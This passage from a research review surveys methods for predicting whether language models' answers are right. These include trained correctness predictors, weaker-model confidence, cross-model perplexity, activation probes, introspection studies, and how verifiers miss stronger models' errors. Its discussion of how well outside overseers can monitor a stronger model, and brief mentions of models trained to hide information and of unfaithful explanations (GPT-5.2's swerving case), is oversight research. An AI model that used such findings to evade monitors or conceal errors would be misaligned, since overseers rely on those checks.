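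Assessors also learn from features that have little to do with the skill a question tests. Zhou and colleagues expect a good deal of the predictability in their data to come from how unusual a question is, how much work it takes and how easy its answer is to guess. *PredictaBoard* examines the worst mistakes of its best assessor, which predicted GPT-4o's results. The wrong answers it rated safest were mostly to short, seemingly simple questions from many subjects. The right answers it rated riskiest were to very long questions, many about law or engineering. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered a long question about a Detroit shop owner who carried cash to Canada, but the assessor had given it only a 35% chance of doing so.

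The researchers consider the assessor's estimates reasonable and say the problem is that the target fails on simple questions. They may be right, but the pattern also suggests that the assessor used length and topic as substitutes for difficulty. Such an assessor will miss a strong model's most surprising errors, because they occur on questions that look easy.

*100 instances is all you need* tests more directly how much information about the target improves an assessor's predictions. The method is meant to avoid grading thousands of answers for every new model. It runs the new target on about 100 reference questions and records the results as a list of ones and zeros. A "generic" assessor, trained on the results of older models, combines this list with the features of a new question to predict whether the target will answer it correctly. In one experiment, the older models were OpenAI models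 up to GPT-3.5 and the new targets were four versions of GPT-4, so the training results came entirely from weaker models.

The paper compares this generic assessor with two others. One learns from the target's own answers to the whole training set. The other pools the older models' results and ignores which model it is predicting, so it can only learn what is difficult for models in general. On familiar kinds of questions, the generic assessor almost always matched or beat the pooled one, and the assessor trained on all the target's answers did better still, though usually by a small margin. Knowledge of the target therefore helps, and 100 graded answers can supply much of it. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

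The order was less consistent on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The pooled assessor sometimes beat the generic one, and even the assessor with full information did poorly on some sets of questions. What an assessor learns about a particular target therefore seems to transfer less well to new kinds of questions than what it learns about difficulty in general.

Models differ in ways that a single scale of difficulty can't capture. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, even though its abilities total 9 and the demands total 5. A model with the same ability levels in a different order might succeed.

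Difficulty for people isn't a reliable guide to difficulty for a model either. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether the open model GPT-OSS would solve competition mathematics problems. One used difficulty scores based on human results, and the other used a probe on the model's activations before it began to answer. The two gave different results, which suggests the probe detected a form of difficulty specific to the model. An outside assessor can learn about this kind of difficulty only from the target's graded answers.

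Even a perfect assessor that sees only the question would miss some errors if the target doesn't always give the same answer. If the target gets a question right on seven out of ten attempts, the best possible prediction is a 70% chance of a correct answer each time. The assessor therefore gives the same score to the seven right answers and the three wrong ones.

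## How much does reading the answer add?

Letting a predictor read the target's answer usually improves its ranking. In the most direct comparisons, AUROC is 0.04 to 0.12 higher than with the question alone. The gain is largest when the predictor has more knowledge of the subject than the target, so a weaker predictor benefits less. Training the predictor on graded answers from many models can make up for some of this disadvantage.

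### Borrowing a weaker model's confidence

In 2023, users of GPT-4 and Claude couldn't see the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They could ask GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number, but it gave only eight different numbers across 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. Half the time the number was 0.9, and answers with the same stated confidence can't be ranked against each other.

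Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave each question to both GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They kept GPT-4's answer, but as its confidence score they used the probability that Llama 2 assigned to its own answer. Llama 2 was the weaker model, answering 58.8% of the questions correctly compared with GPT-4's 73.5%.

Llama 2 never saw GPT-4's answer, so the score would be the same whether that answer was right or wrong. Like the probes on question embeddings, this "surrogate confidence" measures only how hard a question is likely to be, but it needs no training. Llama 2's successes correlated more closely with GPT-4's (0.39) than those of its smaller 13-billion-parameter version did (0.19), which may be why the larger model was the better surrogate.

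Shrivastava and colleagues mainly report the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, which is the accuracy of the answers kept, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers kept). On these questions, random scores would give 73.5%, which is GPT-4's accuracy when every answer is kept, and a perfect ranking would give about 95%.

| Score for GPT-4's answers | Area under coverage-accuracy curve | AUROC |
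|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's confidence | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Both combined | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence over repeated samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Repeated samples combined with Llama 2's confidence | 84.6% | 0.741 |

The best method scored 84.6%, about halfway between random and perfect ranking, but it required asking GPT-4 each question five times. By AUROC, Llama 2's confidence alone was hardly better than GPT-4's own. It was more useful when combined with GPT-4's stated confidence, because Llama 2's probabilities were nearly all different and could break ties. Giving Llama 2 a weight of just 0.1% produced most of the improvement.

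### Training a predictor on many models' answers

Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor that does read the answer. They collected written responses to MMLU questions from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and a judge model graded each response against the correct answer. This gave them about 10,000 training examples per model.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to predict whether a target model's response was correct. Each training example contained the target's name, the question, the response and a request to say whether the response was correct, followed by the grade, "yes" or "no". The predictor's score was the probability it gave to "yes". They tested it on about 3,500 questions that didn't appear in its training examples for any target, so it couldn't have seen another model's graded answer to the same question.

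Xiao and colleagues call the pooled predictor a Generalized Correctness Model. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one target's answers. The pooled predictor was better for all eight targets, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. The largest gain in AUROC, from 0.776 to 0.840, was on Qwen2.5-72B, the largest target. Longer training didn't close the gap. On Llama3.1-8B, a single-target predictor trained until it stopped improving reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.912 for a pooled predictor trained in the same way.

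The pooled predictor also beat much larger models' confidence in their own answers. On Llama3-70B's answers, it was 82.2% accurate, 2.4 points better than Llama3-70B's own confidence, and its AUROC was 0.849 compared with 0.584. But this compares a trained predictor with an untrained one. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B on its own graded answers, its AUROC rose to 0.788, which removes most of the AUROC difference.

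The predictor's training data included no answers from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. For this model, the predictor's main advantage over Qwen3-32B's own confidence was better calibration, with a calibration error of 0.029 compared with 0.073. Its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.877 compared with 0.861), and accuracy was practically the same.

The difference can be large in selective prediction. When Xiao and colleagues allowed a 5% error rate among the answers kept from Llama3-70B, the pooled predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on that model alone.

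The researchers trained versions of the predictor on only part of the exchange to measure how much each part contributes. The table shows each version's AUROC on answers from Llama3.1-8B.

| The predictor sees | Trained on this target only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

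For the predictor trained on eight models, reading the answer letter adds 0.071, and reading the rest of the response adds another 0.038. Part of the second gain may come from wording that tends to accompany errors, which the predictor can learn to recognize without knowing the subject.

On TriviaQA, this predictor ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on that dataset. Its probabilities needed adjusting, but afterward its calibration was nearly as good too. Training on both datasets improved the ranking on each, but made calibration slightly worse on TriviaQA.

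Pooling models also helps beyond questions with short answers. Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Spider, a benchmark where models turn plain-language requests into database queries. A predictor trained on the graded queries of six models had an AUROC of 0.891 on Qwen2.5-7B's queries, compared with 0.838 for a predictor trained on that model's queries alone.

### When the predictor knows less than the target

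The target in these comparisons, Llama3.1-8B, is about the same size as the predictor, so the gains from reading its answers may not hold for a stronger target. A second experiment is more informative because one model was stronger than the other. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger model, and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, first from the question alone and then with the response. The table gives the AUROC of each combination.

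| Predictor and target | Question only | With the response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicting Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 | 0.122 |
| Qwen predicting itself | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.075 |
| Llama predicting Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 | 0.052 |
| Llama predicting itself | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.041 |

Qwen and Llama were almost equally good at predicting whether an answer would be correct when they saw only the question, and neither had a consistent advantage in predicting its own correctness. Reading the response helped Qwen much more than Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing the answers to more of the questions, which lets it recognise more of the wrong responses.

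Llama predicting Qwen is the only case here with a weaker predictor. Llama gained less than half as much from reading Qwen's responses as Qwen gained from reading Llama's. Its verdicts were 84.4% accurate, compared with 83.5% for approving every answer. The capability gap was only about five points, so a much weaker predictor might gain even less.

Results from the Gemma3 family are consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma3 to judge the answers of the largest, Gemma3-27B, which was right 78.8% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter version judged 79.4% of the answers correctly, the 12-billion version 81.2%, and Gemma3-27B itself 82.5%. The smallest model was therefore hardly more accurate than approving every answer would have been, although it may still have ranked the answers usefully.

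A broader record of past answers can make up for a predictor's lack of knowledge. The pooled Qwen3-8B predictor, which learned from the graded answers of Qwen2.5-72B and seven other models, had an AUROC of 0.840 on Qwen2.5-72B's answers. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about nine times larger but learned only from Qwen2.5-72B's graded answers. Llama3-70B had a lower AUROC of 0.784, and Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as the small predictor on its own answers, at 0.838.

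### Small predictors and current models

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to much stronger targets. Its predictor was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, more than half of which include images. On new questions, the predictor's AUROC was between 0.852 and 0.862 for each of the four strongest targets.

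The trained predictor's size hardly mattered, since a version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well, but more training data clearly helped. Untrained methods did poorly on the same kind of material. On a test set of 1,953 answers, the trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the target models' stated confidence and 0.532 for GPT-5-mini when the researchers asked it to judge the answers.

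Agreement with a weak model also failed to predict whether the target's answer was right. Hayes and colleagues sampled five answers from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and counted how many matched the target's. On the questions without images, this count had an AUROC of 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The test counted only exact matches in wording, which penalises correct answers phrased differently. Still, the result suggests that comparing answers may not work when the second model can rarely solve the problem.

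The AUROC of 0.863 overstates how well the predictor judges individual answers. The prompt normally includes the benchmark's name, and accuracy ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another. Ranking answers only by their benchmark's average accuracy would give an AUROC of about 0.75. Within single benchmarks, the predictor's AUROC averaged 0.793. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed set of recent questions, but only 0.653 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

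The researchers also hid the question and left the answer. AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.805, so most of the signal remained. But the prompt still included the benchmark's name, so this doesn't establish how much of the signal came from the answer.

A better test compares answers to the same question. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some target models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. Question difficulty can't distinguish between answers to the same question, yet the predictor ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.726. It could have done this by giving higher scores to answers labeled with better models' names, so the researchers kept the name fixed and swapped in other models' answers. The scores still tracked correctness, with an AUROC of 0.705.

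This is strong evidence that a small model can get useful information from a much stronger model's answer, but it is less clear what that information is. The predictor may partly recognise the writing style of the more accurate models, and swapping the names doesn't rule this out. Explicit hedging seems to matter little, since adding or removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" barely changed the AUROC.

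Simple features of the text can also help predict errors. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested basic classifiers that used surface features of the question, the model's answer and its reasoning about its confidence. On three of six benchmarks, the classifiers matched or beat the confidence the model gave when asked 20 times.

Reading the answer may add less when the answer is a computer program. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compared ways to predict whether a program is correct without running it, including some that use a model's internal activations. Much of what these predictors detected was about the problem rather than the particular program, so they were better suited to deciding which problems need checking than to choosing between several programs for the same problem.

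The *Pinocchio* predictor also worked on models it hadn't seen in training. Its AUROC was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the training, and averaged 0.814 over 13 unseen models. Training on the four strongest models alone gave an average of 0.649 on 11 unseen targets, and adding three weaker models to the training data raised this to 0.814. Many of the unseen targets were themselves small or older models, so the improvement may be smaller for a new frontier model.

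When the researchers left five benchmarks at a time out of training, the predictor did almost as well on those (average AUROC 0.875) as on the ones they kept (0.877). Training on many kinds of questions may therefore help a predictor handle new ones, although a new benchmark can still resemble one used in training.

Even so, an operator who accepted at most 5% errors could keep only 14% to 21% of the answers from three of the targets, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. These benchmarks are deliberately difficult, and the share would be larger on everyday questions that the targets usually get right.

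### Measuring how surprising an answer is

A verifier can score an answer without being trained on graded answers. Language models write by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and they can do the same for text another model wrote.

Gorbett and Jana use this in their low-compute form of disagreement, which they call cross-model perplexity. For an answer of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, it is:

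cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(tₖ | question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁))

Here p is the verifier's probability for each token, given the question and the part of the answer before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The result is 1 if the verifier was certain of every token, and it rises as the answer becomes less probable.

In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The right answer is 1941, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability. Suppose the verifier reads the year as two tokens and assigns a probability of 0.8 to "19" and 0.05 to "42". The perplexity of "1942" is then 1/√(0.8 × 0.05) = 5. If the verifier assigns 0.8 to "41", the perplexity of "1941" is 1/√(0.8 × 0.8) = 1.25.

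The same pass through the verifier also gives cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the verifier was about each token, whatever the target wrote:

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) × Σₖ Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

The inner sum runs over every possible token w at position k. In the example, a verifier that puts most of its probability on "1941" has low entropy even though the target's answer is wrong. Perplexity is therefore the better measure when the verifier gives the right answer a high probability, while entropy can flag questions on which the verifier is uncertain.

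Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs of small models on MMLU. Cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the target's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of the 15 pairs. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct performed close to chance.

A direct question is sometimes more informative than this, but the result depends heavily on which model does the checking. When Xiao and colleagues tested untrained predictors, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 on five targets, while Mistral-7B ranged from 0.51 to 0.63 on the same targets.

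Cross-model perplexity did less well on other tasks. On grade-school mathematics, its mean AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.584 for the target's own entropy. On trivia questions without a supporting text, it scored 0.750 and the target's own entropy scored 0.779. When the models could read a supporting text, cross-model perplexity fell to 0.656, while cross-model entropy scored 0.743, slightly better than the target's own entropy. Perplexity can also penalise a correct answer if the verifier assigns its wording a low probability.

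No verifier in this study was weaker than its target, so the closest cases are two MMLU pairs with almost equal accuracy. When OLMo-7B checked Mistral-7B, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.584, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.720. When Llama-1B checked Qwen-0.5B, the two measures were about equal, at 0.580 and 0.588. Much of the benefit in the other pairs may therefore come from the verifier's greater knowledge.

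Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training matter more than superior ability on MMLU. Across all the MMLU pairs, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity had almost no correlation with the capability gap, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. But the verifiers in the best of these pairs were still 5 to 15 points more accurate than their targets. On trivia with a supporting text, a larger advantage for the verifier clearly helped.

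### What the methods cost

The main choice is between paying for graded answers in advance and paying for more computation on each new answer.

| Method | Graded answers | Computation for each answer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate confidence (Shrivastava and colleagues) | None, apart from any used to choose the weights | One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, plus five GPT-4 samples for the best version |
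| Predictor trained on eight models (Xiao and colleagues) | About 80,000 | One pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, about 0.125 seconds |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B shown similar past answers (Xiao and colleagues) | About 10,000 to search through | Written reasoning with a long prompt, about 2.6 seconds |
| *Pinocchio* (Hayes and colleagues) | 32,419 | One pass through a model of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, about 0.1 seconds for the largest |
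| Cross-model perplexity or entropy (Gorbett and Jana) | None | One pass through the verifier |
| Comparing the verifier's own answer (Gorbett and Jana) | None | The verifier writes a full answer |

Training a predictor takes few resources compared with collecting the data. Hayes and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter predictor in two to three hours on four GPUs. According to Xiao and colleagues, running Qwen3-32B with past examples on a single test of 3,511 answers takes more resources than training a predictor for one target. Verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict must also generate text for every answer they check.

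A trained predictor may need fewer graded answers than these totals. Hayes and colleagues reached 96% of their full performance with 5,000 examples and 91% with 2,000. For a new target model, they could keep the trained predictor and adjust only its probabilities. With 100 graded answers from each of four open models, this adjustment reduced the average calibration error from 0.259 to 0.058.

Finding enough mistakes is harder when the target is strong. Hayes and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which strong models scored between 20% and 80%, because easier ones produced too few wrong answers to learn from. They included questions with images partly for this reason, and learning from the mistakes on those questions also improved predictions on text when difficult text examples were scarce. The method still requires questions with known answers that the target often gets wrong.

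## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outsider does?

In tests so far, an external predictor has lost little accuracy from being unable to read the target's activations, which might contain signs that the target is about to fail. Probes on another model's activations usually predict the target's correctness about as well as probes on the target's own. The target's own activations have a small advantage on factual questions that only one of the two models answers correctly.

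Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing your own mental states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behavior. In correctness prediction, a target model has privileged knowledge if it contains information about whether its answer will be right, and an outsider can't get that information from the question or from another model.

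### Why an outsider has to take the same test

A model's activations contain information about its errors. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the activations of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to predict whether the models' answers were right. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, the best classifier was 77.9% accurate, compared with 59.9% for asking the model how confident it was in its answer and 59.1% for always predicting the more common outcome.

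But this information may not be private, because an obscure question could leave similar traces in the activations of any model that reads it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore requires a model to beat a different model that has the same outside information. Some apparent self-knowledge fails this test. An earlier study found that a model could report its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But as *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts, a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the prompt and generated text.

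*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input matched the models' predictions.

### Probes on the target and on its peers

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied this comparison to correctness. They gave each question to a target model and to other models, and recorded each model's activations at the question's last token, before any answer. They then trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether the target would answer correctly. They measured privileged knowledge as the AUROC of the probe on the target's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations.

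The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size. Three datasets tested factual recall and two tested mathematics. On the full test sets, the target model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than another model's activations did. Gemma's activations had a slight advantage in predicting its own correctness on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness. Gemma may therefore just represent questions more usefully.

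This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that Qwen and Llama had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness from the question alone. However, Ashuach and colleagues suspected that such tests miss privileged knowledge because models succeed and fail on many of the same questions. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

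Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, only the first is right on 100, and only the second is right on the other 100. A predictor has perfect information about which questions the second model will get right but no information specific to the first, so it predicts that the first will do the same as the second. Its predictions about the first model are correct on 800 questions and wrong on the 200 where the models differ, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

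Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these disputed questions, signs that the other model will succeed no longer suggest that the target will too. The researchers still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disputed ones could have learned to predict the other model's result and reverse it.

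The table shows the AUROC advantage of the target's own activations on the factual datasets, averaged over layers. The results come from an extended version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both a target and a source of outside probes.

| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disputed | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
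| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.014 | 0.000 |

Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage on disputed factual questions at about 5%, meaning that the target's own activations close about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, this raises the AUROC from about 0.50 to 0.53. Even a probe with full access to the target is therefore barely better than guessing on these questions, although the best single layers do somewhat better than the average.

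The disputed questions are the right place to look for privileged knowledge, but they exaggerate how much an overseer loses without it. An outside probe learns to predict partly from signs that its own model will succeed. These signs are useful on most questions but misleading on the disputed ones, which make up only about a fifth of the factual data. Across all the questions, outside probes perform almost as well as inside ones.

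In mathematics, probes on the target's own activations had no advantage over outside probes, even on disputed questions. On the MATH dataset, they did 0.004 to 0.011 worse. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, outside probes often did better, although the three smaller models disagreed with each other on only 142 to 216 of about 1,000 questions.

One explanation is that a mathematical problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what the particular model has memorised. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This is consistent with a signal that builds up as the model tries to recall the fact.

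Even for factual questions, much of the information that predicts errors is available to an outsider. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the target's activations for these reduced questions. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' improvement over guessing. On GSM1K they dropped to about chance, since the nouns in a word problem don't show how many steps it takes.

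Comparisons between models of similar size don't show whether a much weaker outsider would do as well. Qwen3-32B provides a partial test, because every outside probe for it used a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On all the TriviaQA questions, the best of these probes had an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the probe on Qwen3-32B's own activations. The smaller models did slightly worse on disputed questions in two of the three factual datasets. A fourfold difference in size therefore did little to worsen the outsider's predictions, though Qwen3-32B is much weaker than the strongest current models.

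### What models say about their own abilities

Probes can find information that a model doesn't report when asked. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested models' self-reports by asking 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. They then compared the yes-or-no replies with the models' results.

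On factual tasks, the replies mostly followed a single scale of difficulty that the models shared. Suppose three questions have difficulties of 2, 5 and 8. If one model answers yes up to a difficulty of 4 and another up to 7, they disagree about the middle question. Their disagreement reflects how readily each model answers yes, and doesn't help predict which of them will get the question right.

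Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to test whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider does. They checked whether the more confident model did better when one said it could solve a problem and the other said it couldn't. On general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance averaged only 0.037. The correlation disappeared for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy.

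Competition mathematics was an apparent exception, where the average was 0.072 and the effect remained among equally accurate models. The effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. Many of the reasoning models solved the problem before saying whether they could, so their confidence came from an attempt.

The shared scale was also a poor guide to difficulty on questions where the models' results and replies varied. On the general-knowledge questions, its correlation with a similar scale for the models' actual results was 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions that nearly all models got right, got wrong or answered with the same reply.

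For each test, Moran and Whiting then asked one representative model 20 times about its own ability and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single replies. The table gives each measure's AUROC for predicting whether the representative model was right.

| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | All models' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
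| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The pooled confidence was better in six of the seven cases and practically equal in the other. This is evidence against models having much usable self-knowledge, but it doesn't mean a single weaker model would do as well as the pool. The pool includes models stronger than the one being judged, and averaging many replies removes some of their individual errors.

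### Predicting what a model will do

The best-known evidence for privileged access is about whether a model can predict its own behavior, not whether it can tell when it is wrong. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their answers to given prompts, such as the second character. They trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained a second model on the same examples. They then tested how well both predicted the first model's behavior on new kinds of prompts.

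Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. Its predictions then matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (35.4% compared with 21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behavior. This suggests that it was not just repeating memorized facts about itself.

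The advantage had limits. Models couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, propose a simpler explanation for such results: models are good at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. They compared 21 open models' stated judgments about grammar and word choice with the probabilities the models assigned to the same text. After accounting for similarity between models, they found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. But these models had not been trained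 to predict themselves, which Binder and colleagues found was necessary.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at predicting themselves and attributes this to the concepts each has learned. On this view, a model doesn't need to observe its own processing to have this advantage, and an outsider similar to the target might share some of it.

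Results from later experiments still conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own processing did so better than other models trained to explain it, including more capable ones. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

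In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also found no advantage for the model itself, using a more varied set of behaviors. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior or each other's. For both models, the outsider predicted the changes as well as the model itself did. The researchers don't know why the 2025 study found an advantage with the same two models, but they suggest that the effect may be fragile or need more training data on varied tasks.

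They also tested whether access to activations helps an outsider. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits on Gemma with an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, and 0.808 to 0.812 when given one of three tools for interpreting Gemma's activations. Two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. Similar tools have helped in experiments where researchers trained a model to hide something, so this result may not hold when a model is deliberately concealing something.

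### Letting the target explain itself

An overseer who can't see the target model's activations can still ask the model to explain its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help outsiders predict a model's behavior. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models would then predict its decision about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

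The study measures the share of the possible improvement that an explanation provides:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Explanations produced gains of 11% to 37% across 18 target models. The five predictors included small models such as gpt-oss-20b, so a predictor doesn't need to be as strong as the target to benefit from explanations.

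Most of this benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. When the researchers substituted an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A predictor that starts at 70% accuracy would lose about 0.5 to 1.3 points of accuracy. This drop was consistent across all five model families, even when the other model was stronger, which is evidence for a small amount of privileged knowledge.

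Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the target, every predictor that read the explanation made the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

### Why predicting behavior differs from predicting correctness

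A model can predict its own behavior better than an outsider can and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it is asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it can work out "Sydney" internally and correctly reply "y". But if it is asked whether that answer would be right, it can only check it against the same false information. Binder and colleagues note this difference. The behaviors they tested are simple functions of the model's answer, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

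The findings on behavior are therefore compatible with those on correctness, but similar experiments on behavior have given opposite results.

Self-knowledge can still help with errors that come from uncertainty. If a model splits its probability among Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra, that suggests its answer may be wrong. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could use these probabilities to state its confidence. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions could come from a similar signal. They also cite earlier work in which a model's activations looked the same when it recalled a false fact as when it recalled a true one.

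Different knowledge is more useful for catching a model's confident mistakes than access to its activations. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a weaker model that correctly identifies Canberra as the capital can detect the error from the answer alone.

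## What happens to error detection as the stronger model pulls ahead?

As target models get stronger, verifiers catch a smaller share of their errors. In the broadest experiment, one verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong math solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. A stronger verifier often helps less than expected, because it also misses strong models' mistakes. Researchers have fitted curves for how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows, but only for games in which the stronger model is trying to win.

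### Fifteen models checking one another

The figures of 68% and 17% come from *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The team drew 2,347 mathematical problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Each model gave reasoned verdicts on solutions from all 15 models, including itself, for a total of 225 pairings.

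The verifier in the example, Qwen2.5-72B, was stronger than the weak target, Llama-3.1-8B, but weaker than the strong one, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is less than half the verifier's size but better at mathematics. On one group of hard problems, it succeeded in about 60% of its attempts and the verifier in about 40%. In all three subject areas, nearly all the verifiers caught fewer errors as the targets improved.

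Acceptance of correct solutions stayed high. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of them, and the share approached 100% for the strongest targets. A verifier that accepts nearly everything gives approvals that carry little information:

odds of being right after approval = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

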